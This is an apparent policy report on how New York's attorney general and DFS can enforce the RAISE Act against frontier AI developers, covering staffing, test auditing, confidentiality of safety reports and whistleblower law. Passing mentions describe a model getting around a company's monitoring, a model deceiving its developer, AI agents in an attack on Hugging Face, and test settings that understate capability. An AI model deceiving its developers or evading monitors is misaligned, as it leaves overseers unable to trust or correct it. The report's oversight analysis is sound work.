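With the pricing law, the office warned the public, waited for outsiders to find a suspicious practice and then asked the company for documents. It followed this sequence partly because the pricing law requires it to give notice before suing over a missing price disclosure. The RAISE Act has no such requirement, so an AI developer that counted on a warning letter would be relying on the office's custom.

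Instacart was a convenient first target because it was a household name, the study had already attracted criticism, and grocery prices matter to voters. The equivalent under the RAISE Act would be a famous chatbot company whose safety claims a journalist or outside researcher had already questioned. Most large frontier developers are famous, so this rules out few companies. But it suggests that a well-publicized failure will get the attorney general's attention sooner than a more dangerous one that nobody outside the company has noticed.

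One known target is too few to establish a pattern, and the lack of lawsuits does not show that the office is lenient. Companies may be complying, or the office may have unannounced investigations under way. Its cases are also often slow. EyeMed discovered its data breach in July 2020 and did not settle until 2022, so an investigation of a companion chatbot that began in November 2025 could easily still be unfinished.

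## Staff, technical expertise and preparations for January 2027

The number of cases the attorney general's office can bring depends on its staff, none of whom has handled the kind of case the RAISE Act adds. In November 2026 the office announced a unit for AI cases and was still hiring for it. The Department of Financial Services (DFS) is also building a new office, but it has a funding source that the attorney general lacks.

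### The Bureau of Internet and Technology

The bureau grew out of an Internet Bureau that the office ran under Eliot Spitzer, attorney general from 1999 to 2006. Announcements from 2024 and 2025 name Kim Berger as its chief. The office does not appear to publish how many lawyers work in the bureau, so its workload is the best clue to its capacity.

The office says it received 1,583 data breach notices in 2017. If it received as many in 2024, and all 12 of its privacy and security settlements that year began with a notice, it reached about one settlement for every 130 notices. This suggests that the bureau has to ignore most notices, but it doesn't prove that the bureau is short of staff, since many notices concern minor mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

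The RAISE Act should create less of this sorting work, although each case will take more technical work. There are probably at most about a dozen large frontier developers, and they will have few incidents to report. A small team could therefore read every framework closely, which the bureau could never do with the security program of every clinic in New York.

The bureau's lawyers can get help from the office's Research and Analytics Department, which employs data scientists. In 2021 the office reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments in a federal proceeding on internet regulation were fake. Investigators who can analyze records on that scale could also search an AI developer's test logs for missing runs. Judging whether a test was good takes a different skill, and there is little public evidence that the office has it. Its 2018 tests of mobile apps needed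 only free software, and its hired experts did badly in its lawsuit against Exxon.

### The ASSET Unit

James announced the ASSET Unit 45 days before the RAISE Act takes effect. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel for the Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, which is in the same division, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*. The office has not announced how many people it plans to hire or how many will be technologists.

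The two teams' work will overlap. For example, hackers might steal both customer records and model weights from an AI developer. The bureau has handled cases about customer records for years, while ASSET will lead cases about any promise in the developer's framework to protect the weights. A single investigation would make more sense, because both claims would depend on the same logs and witnesses.

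ASSET's other subjects include consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, according to StateScoop. The unit will also write policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. Victims of an investment scam that uses a fake celebrity video call the office wanting their money back, so a small unit could easily keep postponing a case about a skipped bioweapons test when nobody has been hurt.

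The attorney general will probably have three years to sue over a breach in January 2027, so a specialist who starts in March could still build the case. The greater risk of hiring late is losing evidence, because by March the developer may have deleted messages or replaced the model.

States generally have trouble staffing AI work. In a November survey by the state chief information officers' association, cited by StateScoop, 75 percent of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mostly manage how governments use AI, so the survey is only indirect evidence about staffing an enforcement unit, but ASSET will be trying to hire some of the same specialists.

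### What DFS has prepared

Governor Hochul brought in the state's information technology and homeland security agencies to help DFS prepare for the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). On 21 September she named Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act at DIGIT, the new DFS office in charge of the Act. Gilman was the office's first full-time employee. DFS staff with knowledge of cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and Hochul promised more hires within weeks or months.

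Gilman had been the chief lawyer at Theta Lake, which sells software for monitoring business communications. He and Phillips both come from legal jobs, which suits the early work of registering companies and setting up procedures, but neither has tested frontier models.

DFS has built a specialist team before. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026), acting superintendent Kaitlin Asrow told legislators that during her four years in charge of research and innovation, DFS tripled the staff that regulated virtual currency companies, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. More recently, DFS increased the staff of its Insurance Frauds Bureau by 28 percent in six months. It has also hired its first chief technology officer (Insurance Journal, *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts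 Staffing*, 2025).

This record suggests that DFS can recruit for an unfamiliar technology, though Asrow was defending a budget and gave no starting headcounts. The comparison is also generous to DIGIT, because DFS staff learned the virtual currency business by licensing companies and examining them regularly. The RAISE Act does not give DIGIT the power to deny developers a license or the right to inspect their models.

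DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. The state says it can act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

DFS does not appear to have proposed any rules under the Act by early December. New York normally requires at least 60 days of public comment on a proposed rule, so only an emergency rule could now be in force on 1 January. On 3 December, DFS asked for information on how banks, financial technology companies and AI developers supervise AI agents that carry out tasks for consumers, as Faridi (2026) explains in *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks*. This request is not a first step toward rules under the Act. DFS may learn something about agents from the answers, but they will not settle what a frontier AI framework must contain.

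The state's most promising source of technical help is a new research center at Binghamton University. The center will test AI systems independently and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), and it will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Chip Dispatch reports that the center is backed by $55 million in donations and capital funding. The state wants it to bring together more than 80 researchers and use the Empire AI consortium's computers, according to the Chinese-language report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

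The center's usefulness to the attorney general is uncertain. The Act does not mention the center or give it access to unreleased models. DFS must also restrict reports about developers' internal use of models to authorized personnel, so university researchers would need its permission to read them. Professors who would willingly review a published framework may also not want to face lengthy cross-examination.

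### Who pays

Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, large frontier developers pay DFS's direct and indirect operating expenses for "administering the obligations imposed by this article". DFS divides these expenses among them, but the Act sets no maximum and does not explain how to calculate each company's share. If DIGIT cost $6 million a year and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which is also the maximum penalty the attorney general can seek for a first violation.

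This provision does not give the attorney general a share. She could argue that suing violators is part of administering the Act, but DFS collects the money, and the separate section on her lawsuits does not mention costs. The Act also does not direct the penalties she wins to her office, so they would normally go to the state treasury. ASSET will therefore depend on the office's ordinary budget. New York's fiscal year begins on 1 April, so the first state budget drawn up since the unit's announcement will take effect three months after the Act does.

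The money could still help the Attorney General indirectly. DFS could use it to hire people who understand AI testing, and they could explain incident reports when they pass them to ASSET. An agreement between the two agencies could make this routine. A developer might object to paying to prepare a lawsuit against itself, so the agreement would be safer if it covered only reviews that DFS needed for its own work.

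### Checking one capability test

A hypothetical case shows what expertise the office would need. A developer promises in its framework that before each release it will give the final version of the model 100 difficult biology questions, with the model's safeguards off and ten attempts at each question. The model passes a question if any attempt succeeds, and a score of 50 or more triggers extra protections. The developer reports a score of 20 and releases the model without the extra protections, but an employee tells the attorney general that the test was not done properly.

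| Step | What investigators need to learn | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the promise | Which test, model version, settings and passing score the framework requires | A lawyer, with help on technical terms |
| 2. Identify the model | Whether the company tested the version it released | A digital forensics examiner or machine learning engineer |
| 3. Check the settings | How many attempts the model had, and whether its safeguards were off | A specialist in AI testing |
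| 4. Check the logs | Whether staff left out any runs or changed any scores | A data analyst |
| 5. Check the grading | Whether the answers marked wrong really were wrong | A biologist who knows about weapons risks |
| 6. Judge the effort | Whether the testers drew out the model's full ability | A specialist in AI testing |
| 7. Repeat the test | Whether the model gets a similar score | An engineer with access to the model and enough computing power |

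Step 2 may be simpler than it sounds if the company recorded a hash of the weights it tested. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing the file changes the code. An examiner can compare the recorded hash with the hash of the released version. Without a recorded hash, investigators would have to reconstruct the model's history from training records.

The settings in step 3 can greatly change the result. Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. With one attempt per question, its expected score is 20. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so with ten attempts the expected score is about 89. In practice, the increase would be smaller because some questions would be much harder than others. But a company that allowed only one attempt could truthfully report a 20 for a model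 that would have easily passed the threshold under the promised test.

The attorney general could win on this point without a biologist. The framework called for ten attempts, the logs record one, and the Act does not require her to prove that the difference mattered. She would use the later steps mainly to show that the violation was severe, which affects the penalty.

The Attorney General would need technical experts much more if the developer had promised only "rigorous" testing in its framework. Logs alone can't show whether testing was rigorous, so her expert would have to persuade a judge that competent testers would have done more. Repeating the test might not settle the matter either, because scores vary by chance. A model with an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will score between 40 and 60 about 19 times out of 20, so an original score of 47 and a repeat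 score of 54 could both be honestly reported.

### Whether the office can hire the expertise it lacks

Government lawyers routinely bring cases about subjects they never studied. The New York Attorney General's office has tried cases about opioids and carbon costs by hiring expert witnesses, and it could do the same for AI. It can also question the developer's engineers under oath. For a single lawsuit, the office needs perhaps two or three credible experts for a few months, and hiring them temporarily is much easier than recruiting them as permanent staff.

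Other states may do some of the technical work first. Chip Dispatch reports that an Illinois law taking effect in 2027 requires independent audits of developers' compliance, and that California is speeding up its own independent audit system. An auditor who had already matched the model version and checked the settings would save New York several steps, although an audit that cleared the company would help the company's defense. The proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop.

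The opposing argument is that unusually few people are experts in AI testing, and the developers employ many of them at salaries the state cannot match. Independent evaluators often depend on the same companies for access to models, so they could lose future work by testifying for the state. The office could look for academics with no such ties, but they may know less about how the companies run their tests.

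Getting access to the models is even harder. A data security expert can examine a copy of a clinic's server, but usually only the developer can run an unreleased frontier model. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that AI companies often use more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were running on an unreleased research model. The attorney general could ask a court for permission to test such a model after suing, but she would have to draft her complaint without having tested it.

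This difficulty affects some cases much more than others. ASSET could probably handle a missing transparency report, a late incident report or a clearly skipped test with lawyers, data analysts and an occasional consultant. A dispute about whether testers tried hard enough would require scarce experts and, ideally, the original model. The developer may have retired that model, and the Act does not require it to keep the old weights. A DFS record-keeping rule could require this, but storing old weights securely would cost developers money and increase the risk of theft.

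## Confidential safety documents and what the attorney general can see

The attorney general's experts need a developer's documents to check its tests. Under the RAISE Act, the most revealing documents stay with the developer or go to DFS, and the public cannot see most of them. The attorney general can probably get any of them if she knows to ask for them.

### Where each document goes

| Document | Who holds it | How the attorney general can get it | Public access |
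|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework and transparency reports | Anyone | Online | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Unredacted originals | The developer | Subpoena | None, unless a state agency obtains a copy |
| Report of a critical safety incident | DFS | Transfer from DFS, or subpoena to the developer | Exempt |
| 24-hour emergency notice | Police or another suitable authority | Request to that authority, or subpoena | No express exemption |
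| Summary of risks from internal use | DFS | Transfer from DFS, or subpoena to the developer | Probably exempt |
| Disclosure statement | DFS | Request to DFS | No express exemption |

The New York State Senate's text of the Act lets developers redact trade secrets, security information, and anything else they must remove to protect public safety or comply with another law.

The attorney general could argue that a framework violates the Act if the developer redacted a passage merely because it was embarrassing. To prove this, she would need the unredacted version, which the developer must keep for five years. That is probably longer than she has to sue for RAISE Act penalties, but a year less than she has to bring fraud claims under Executive Law 63(12). A developer that deleted the unredacted version early would violate the Act, but section 1427 provides no penalty for that.

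### Transfers and subpoenas

When DFS decides whether to pass an incident report or risk summary to the attorney general, it may weigh any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. A developer could ask DFS to withhold a report on those grounds, but DFS would have little reason to agree, because the Act exempts the reports DFS passes on from public records requests.

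The attorney general can also subpoena the developer for its own copy. The RAISE Act does not give her a subpoena power, so she would rely on the one in section 63 of the Executive Law, which she normally uses to investigate repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. A developer suspected of one late report might ask a court to quash the subpoena, arguing that nothing was repeated. She could answer that she cannot know whether other reports were late until she investigates. Courts usually side with the office in these disputes. Once she has sued, she can also demand documents through ordinary pretrial discovery.

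The attorney general is more likely to have trouble finding out that a document exists, because the Department of Financial Services may keep an incident report to itself and the final Act lacks the right of access that was in the June 2025 bill.

### The Freedom of Information Law

New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL) lets anyone ask a state agency for its records. Under the New York State Senate's *Access to agency records* (2025), the agency must provide them unless an exemption applies, and it needs a "particularized and specific justification" for each refusal. Five exemptions matter most for AI safety documents:

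- **Another statute:** a state or federal law specifically exempts the record.
- **Trade secrets and competitive injury:** the record is a trade secret, or a company supplied the information and its release would substantially injure the company's competitive position.
- **Law enforcement:** release would, for example, interfere with an investigation or identify a confidential source. If DFS refused a request because of the attorney general's investigation, it would need her office to confirm the interference.
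- **Life or safety:** release could endanger someone.
- **Information technology security:** release would jeopardize the security of an agency's systems, or those of a company that has shared information with it.

Courts read these exemptions narrowly. In the 1980s a reporter looking into abuse of sick leave asked the Albany police for the dates on which the president of the officers' union had missed work. The Court of Appeals upheld the release. As Simons (1986) explained in *Capital Newspapers Division of the Hearst Corp. v. Burns*, it generally doesn't matter who is asking or why. An AI company can therefore request a rival's documents as easily as a journalist can. An agency may also choose to release an exempt record unless another law forbids it.

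A company that wants to protect a trade secret should claim the exemption in writing, with reasons, when it submits the document. The New York State Senate's *General provisions relating to access to records; certain cases* then requires the agency to store the information separately and to notify the company if someone requests it. A company that never claimed the exemption isn't guaranteed this notice. Once notified, the company has ten business days to justify the secrecy, and the agency then has seven business days to decide. The losing side has seven business days to appeal within the agency, which must rule within ten business days. The process can take up to 34 business days, or almost seven weeks. A company that loses has 15 days to go to court, where it must prove that the exemption applies.

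Journalists can wait much longer. In February 2024, New York City's environmental agency rejected an appeal for records about the air after the September 11 attacks, and a judge did not find that refusal arbitrary until May 2026, according to 9/11 Health Watch's *Court Issues Ruling Against New York City* (2026). That account comes from the side that wanted the records.

### The test for competitive injury

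The leading test for withholding records to prevent competitive harm comes from a dispute over textbooks. In 1992 a bookstore near a state university campus on Long Island requested the list of books the campus store was using. The Court of Appeals held that the list was a public record but that the state could withhold it to prevent competitive harm, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Documents kept by company acting as agent for university* (1996). The company must face actual competition and be likely to suffer substantial injury from disclosure. Courts judge the injury by how valuable the information would be to competitors and what it would cost them to get it another way.

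The company also needs good evidence that disclosure would cause harm. In the 2000s Brooklyn's borough president suspected car insurers of avoiding certain neighborhoods, and asked the state's Insurance Department, which later became part of DFS, for the number of policies in each zip code. The insurers submitted 19 pages of statements predicting that competitors would use the figures to target their marketing. In *Matter of Markowitz v Serio*, Pigott (2008) called this evidence "theoretical at best", and the Court of Appeals ordered the department to release the figures. One judge objected that any prediction of harm has to be theoretical.

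Verizon did better in 2025, in a case that began with a Wall Street Journal article about toxic lead in old telephone cables. After the article, state officials asked Verizon for a full inventory of the cables, and four days after the company supplied it, a Journal reporter requested a copy. The state's utility regulator withheld the cables' locations for security reasons but decided to release the amounts. FindLaw's *Verizon New York Inc. v. New York State Public Service Commission* reproduces the appellate decision that stopped the release. A Verizon manager had sworn that several people had spent two months compiling the inventory, that competitors could not produce it themselves, and that one competitor had already used similar information to attack Verizon's network. The court found that disclosure risked real commercial harm, beyond "mere embarrassment".

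An AI developer could make a similar case for a set of biology test questions that took experts months to write. It would struggle to make that case for withholding the fact that it ran a test only once after promising ten attempts. Disclosing this could embarrass the company, but it would give competitors no technology.

Trade secrets get stronger protection. In *Verizon v. NY* (2016), the same court that ruled for Verizon in 2025 held that a proven trade secret is exempt from disclosure even if the company does not show competitive injury. Secret training methods might qualify as trade secrets, but a rule that a safety committee must approve each release probably would not.

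### What the RAISE Act exempts

The Act expressly exempts incident reports that developers submit to DFS, as well as any report that DFS passes to another government body. Its exemption for internal-use summaries is less clear. Section 1422 exempts a report of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But the duty to send DFS these summaries comes from section 1422, and section 1421 does not require developers to send DFS anything.

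The mismatch probably arose when New York's drafters adapted California's law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the duty to send summaries in its section on frameworks and transparency reports, which corresponds to New York's section 1421. The drafters moved the duty to the next section but seem to have left the old reference in place.

A journalist who wanted a summary would argue that FOIL requires a record to be "specifically" exempt, and that courts shouldn't correct the legislature's mistakes. The best precedent is *Matter of Newsday, Inc. v State Dept. of Transp* (Smith, 2005), in which Newsday asked for the state's list of its most dangerous road locations. Federal law kept such lists out of accident lawsuits but did not mention public records requests. The court refused to extend the law beyond its "clear words", and the newspaper got the list.

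DFS would have the stronger case, for three reasons. First, as Simons noted, a statute can exempt records without perfect wording if the legislature clearly intended to keep them confidential. Section 1422 requires DFS to set up a way to submit the summaries "confidentially" and to limit access to authorized staff. Second, the exemption would accomplish little if it did not cover these summaries. Third, the reference to section 1421 may not be a mistake. That section requires a framework to explain how the company assesses risks from internal use, so "pursuant to" could describe the assessments rather than the report to DFS. A one-line amendment would still be safer than leaving a court to choose among these readings.

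The exemption for reports that DFS passes on has a smaller ambiguity. The Act lets DFS transmit "reports" and "summaries" but exempts only a transmitted "report". A requester could therefore argue that a summary in the attorney general's files is unprotected, but this argument is weak because the Act elsewhere calls the same documents reports.

No express FOIL exemption covers an unredacted framework. DFS could adopt a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks, and the attorney general could subpoena one. Either copy would be a state record that the agency could withhold only under FOIL's general exemptions. The Act's grounds for redaction apply to what a developer publishes, not to what an agency releases. They overlap with FOIL's exemptions for trade secrets, safety and computer security, but the agency would have to justify each refusal separately. The same rules apply to the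 test logs and emails that the attorney general collects in an investigation.

The disclosure statement has no express exemption either. DFS must leave the contact details out of its published list of developers, but a journalist could request the rest of a statement, including the names of a private company's large shareholders. The company would then have to show how releasing the names would help its competitors.

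### A journalist's three requests

Suppose a developer reports a critical safety incident to DFS in June 2027, and DFS forwards the report to the attorney general, who opens an investigation and subpoenas the developer's unredacted framework. In August, a journalist asks DFS for the incident report and the developer's latest internal-use summary, and asks the attorney general for the framework.

DFS can refuse to release the incident report because the Act expressly exempts it from disclosure. The attorney general can also refuse to release the copy DFS sent her. The journalist may learn only a little from DFS's anonymized yearly reports. Exemptions are optional, so DFS could release more, but the developer might sue to stop it.

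DFS will probably refuse to release the internal-use summary, and a court would probably uphold the refusal despite the faulty reference. If the court ruled against DFS on that point, the department could still use another exemption to withhold individual passages, such as a description of how a model got around the company's monitoring, but it would have to release the rest.

**The subpoenaed framework.** During the investigation, the attorney general can withhold whatever would interfere with it. She might not want the company's employees to know which promises she is checking, for example. Once the case is over, she has to consider each redacted passage:

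| Redacted passage | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological test questions that could help someone make a weapon | Withhold | Danger to life |
| Layout of the servers that store model weights | Withhold | Computer security |
| Method for getting the best performance out of a model in tests | Withhold if the company proves its value | Trade secret or competitive injury |
| Score that triggers extra safeguards | Probably release | Little use to competitors |
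| Clause letting the chief executive approve a release after a failed test | Release | Embarrassing, but not commercially valuable |

The public would learn the most from the last two passages about whether the company keeps its safety promises. If the attorney general decided to release them, she would also have reason to ask whether the company had needed to redact them.

A refusal under FOIL does not limit anyone's right to obtain records through a lawsuit, so a customer who sues the developer over the same incident could still get these documents. The developer could ask the judge to keep them out of public view.

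### Candor and outside checks

The main argument for secrecy is that companies will tell the state more if the public cannot read what they submit. Congress accepted this argument when it restricted the use of the road safety lists at issue in the Newsday case. Some states had been reluctant to identify their most dangerous roads because accident victims' lawyers could use the lists against them. Similarly, an AI developer has to judge for itself whether a model's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk, and it may be more inclined to decide that it hasn't if it expects its report to become news. A detailed public report could also help hackers steal a model or help other people reproduce the failure.

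According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators drafting SB 53 similarly removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and instead required developers to send confidential summaries to the state.

However, outsiders first noticed the problem in many of the attorney general's technology cases, and the state began investigating lead cables in response to a newspaper article. A researcher who can read only the redacted framework cannot tell whether a company has broken a redacted promise. Someone who learns of an incident cannot check whether the developer reported it, which makes concealment harder to detect.

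The candor argument is most convincing for technical details and a company's doubts about its own models, and much less so for the fact that a company reported an incident. Publishing that fact would give hackers little help and would let journalists and employees notice when a report was missing. Under the Act as written, the job of spotting missing reports falls mainly to DFS and the attorney general, which makes prompt transfers between them more important.

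DFS could use its rulemaking power to change some of this, since section 1429 specifically mentions information after a critical safety incident. A rule could require developers to publish a short notice within 30 days of an incident, omitting details that would help an attacker. The rule would have to leave the original report confidential, because a regulation cannot repeal a statutory exemption.

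Time limits on secrecy would also help. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the public officers law* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would make a company's claim to trade-secret protection expire after three years unless the company applied for an extension and the agency agreed. This would burden developers very little, because most details about an AI model lose their commercial value well before then. But the attorney general will probably also have about three years to sue for penalties, so outsiders would often get the documents too late to prompt a case.

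### Sharing reports with other states

Narayan proposes that New York share developers' confidential AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York would not need a new law, because the Act lets DFS send reports to "other governmental entities" and does not limit these to agencies in New York.

California would often learn of incidents sooner, because New York's deadline is shorter. A report from New York could reach California up to 12 days before the company had to file one there. The states could also compare what a company told each of them. If it told New York that a model had deceived its developer but told California that the same event was a software fault, either attorney general would have a good reason to issue a subpoena.

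Confidentiality is the main difficulty in sharing reports with other states. New York's exemption applies to requests under New York's FOIL, so another state would have to protect its copy under its own law. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports that developers submit to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but that exemption may not cover a report that arrives from New York. A developer could reasonably object to sharing until the receiving state confirms in writing that it can keep the report confidential.

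This platform serves financial regulators, so DFS would be its natural user in New York. Sharing through it would not automatically help the state's attorney general, whose office might still have to ask DFS for reports from other states.

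## Legal protection for AI company employees who report safety concerns

The attorney general can subpoena a developer's test records, but she needs a reason to ask for them. Often only an employee can provide that reason, because outsiders cannot see that a company skipped an internal test. The Department of Financial Services must set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but a skipped test doesn't qualify as such an incident. An engineer who wants to report one to the state will probably have to contact the attorney general directly and risk her job.

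The RAISE Act does not protect AI company employees who report safety concerns. None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's official list concerns employees. In New York, these employees would have to rely mainly on section 740 of the Labor Law, a general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers.

### The section that legislators removed

The first version of the bill, from March 2025, did protect employees. Under the New York State Senate's print, developers could not stop employees from telling the company or the attorney general about a serious risk of "critical harm", or punish them for doing so. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The protection applied even if the company was obeying the law, and it covered corporate officers as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The attorney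 general could sue for up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money would go to the employee.

Legislators dropped the RAISE Act's whistleblower section on 9 June 2025, before the bill passed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm analysis, attributes the removal to the March 2026 amendment, but the section had been removed nine months earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which compares the June bill with California's SB 53, accordingly lists whistleblower protection only for California.

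The sponsors do not appear to have explained the change. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), Assemblymember Bores said he had sent drafts to all the major developers and received their proposed edits before amending the bill. Developers therefore had a chance to object to the employee section, but he did not say that any of them had. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests that the final Act probably lacks new protections because New York's existing ones may already apply. This is a guess about the legislators' motives, but a reasonable one, since section 740 provides much of the same protection.

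### Labor Law 740

Before 2022, Section 740 protected only people who reported an actual violation of law that endangered the public or involved health care fraud, according to an analysis on JD Supra. An employee who was wrong about the law could lose her protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022) explains that the amendments removing these limits took effect on 26 January 2022.

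The current text, which Counsel Stack's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* reproduces, covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who have no employees of their own. They can report a practice of their employer on either of two grounds:

- **Illegality:** they reasonably believe that the practice violates a law, rule or regulation.
- **Danger:** they reasonably believe that it poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

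To be protected, an employee must report the concern to a supervisor or a public body. Public bodies include the attorney general, the Department of Financial Services, legislators and the police, but not newspapers. A Meta employee who leaked research to the press, as happened in 2021, could not rely on this provision for the leak itself.

Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. She can skip this step in any of five situations:

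- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- She reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or otherwise conceal the practice.
- The practice could be expected to endanger a child's welfare.
- She reasonably believes that someone would be physically harmed.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The last exception could matter most at an AI company, where a senior manager may have ordered the staff to skip the test. Employees who give information to a public body already investigating the practice also do not have to tell a supervisor. Once the attorney general has opened a case, her staff can therefore question employees who have never complained to their managers.

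Retaliation includes firing, demotion, threats and attempts to damage a former employee's prospects elsewhere. The worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order the company to give her back her job or an equivalent one, and to pay lost wages and benefits, legal costs and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can add punitive damages if the retaliation was willful, malicious or wanton. But the court can make her pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

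Section 740 gives workers, not the attorney general, the right to sue. James tried to get around a similar limit in 2021, when she sued Amazon under Executive Law 63(12), partly over its treatment of two warehouse workers who had protested about pandemic safety. An appeals court dismissed the retaliation claims in 2022 because federal law leaves disputes over workers' collective protests to the National Labor Relations Board. A case about an engineer who acted alone in reporting a skipped test might avoid that problem, but the attorney general would still have to show that the company's retaliation was repeated or persistent.

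A bill published by the New York State Senate would create whistleblower awards through the attorney general's office and let people with a lawyer apply anonymously. If the program covered RAISE Act cases and tied awards to penalties, the awards would be small compared with the salary and shares a senior AI engineer could lose.

### How the RAISE Act widens the first ground

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise does not necessarily break any law. Without the RAISE Act or a law like it, an engineer who reported a skipped biological test would usually, to be protected, have to show a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. That would be difficult, because the skipped test was meant to reveal whether the model was dangerous.

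Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a large developer that skips a test promised in its framework will violate a statute, and an employee who reports this will qualify under the first ground even if the model is harmless. She won't have to show that the violation was serious, or even that it happened, as long as her belief was reasonable. An engineer in New York could argue that she already has this protection, because California's SB 53 has required compliance with frameworks since January 2026 and section 740 covers violations of any "federal, state or local statute". But a court might decide that "state" means only New York.

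The first ground also covers breaches that the attorney general cannot punish under section 1427. If a start-up with $200 million in revenue concealed a critical safety incident, it would face no RAISE Act penalty, but section 740 would fully protect employees who reported the concealment, because that section has no revenue threshold. The same applies if a large developer never carries out its yearly review and an employee reports it.

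Employees may not know whether the Act covers their company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Under the "reasonable belief" standard, an engineer who reasonably estimated that her employer's model had passed the computing threshold would keep her protection even if the true figure was slightly below it.

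Vague frameworks weaken this protection, just as they weaken the attorney general's case. If a company promises "appropriate testing", an engineer who thinks the tests were poor will find it harder to show a reasonable belief that anyone broke the law. If the framework lets the chief executive approve a release after a failed test, an employee who reports such a release is reporting lawful conduct and must rely on the second ground.

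The removed section would have protected her better in that situation, because it covered an "unreasonable or substantial" risk whether or not the company was complying with the law. It would also have covered a risk of purely financial harm, such as a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of bank records, which may not endanger "public health or safety".

The biggest gap in protection is for outside evaluators. Section 740 protects reports about the worker's own employer. If a developer hires a testing firm and one of the firm's employees learns that the developer has changed the results, her report would concern a client rather than her employer, so section 740 probably would not protect her. The removed section expressly covered contractors' staff who assessed these risks.

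### An engineer in New York and one in San Francisco

Suppose a large developer with offices in Manhattan and San Francisco commits in its framework to running a test for biological weapons risks before every release. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer in each office learns that the company plans to release a model on Friday without the test. Each tells her manager, but the company releases the model anyway. The following Monday, both engineers contact New York's attorney general. On 1 April, the company fires both.

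The New York engineer has a strong claim under section 740. She reported what she believed was a violation of the RAISE Act, and she had given her manager four days to fix it. She would still be protected if the company later proved that a team in London had run the test, provided she had no good reason to know about it. She has until 1 April 2029 to sue.

The company's best defense would be that it fired her for another reason, such as poor work or copying confidential files. She would point to any earlier praise for her work and to the fact that the company fired her less than four weeks after her report. Her case would be weaker if she had downloaded thousands of files unrelated to the test.

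**The San Francisco engineer** reported the same violation. The RAISE Act applies to the model if it is available in New York, no matter where the company skipped the test. But her protection from retaliation depends on employment law, and section 740 does not expressly cover people who work in other states. The section lets a worker sue in the county where the employer has its principal place of business, but that provision does not determine who has a claim.

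The closest precedent from New York's highest court is *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010). Howard Hoffman worked in Atlanta for a company based in New York and alleged that it had fired him because of his age. The Court of Appeals held that he could not sue under the state's human rights law because he had not felt the impact of the firing in New York, even though managers had made the decision there. *Hoffman* did not involve section 740, but the San Francisco engineer's employer would argue that the same reasoning applies.

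California law would protect her better. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of a state or federal statute to "a government or law enforcement agency". That wording seems to include New York's attorney general, although the company might argue that the section covers only violations of California or federal law. She could avoid this dispute by also telling California's attorney general, because the skipped test would violate SB 53 too.

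This matters for New York because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so many of the people best placed to inform New York's attorney general will need California law to protect them.

### Confidentiality agreements and arbitration clauses

AI companies usually require employees to keep technical information secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The removed section would have prohibited agreements that stopped employees from reporting serious risks to the attorney general, but Section 740 does not mention such agreements.

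Courts are often unwilling to enforce a contract that hides lawbreaking from the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court barred a company from using settlement agreements to stop employees from talking to the federal agency investigating it for sexual harassment. The decision does not bind New York's courts, but an engineer at an AI company could use the same reasoning.

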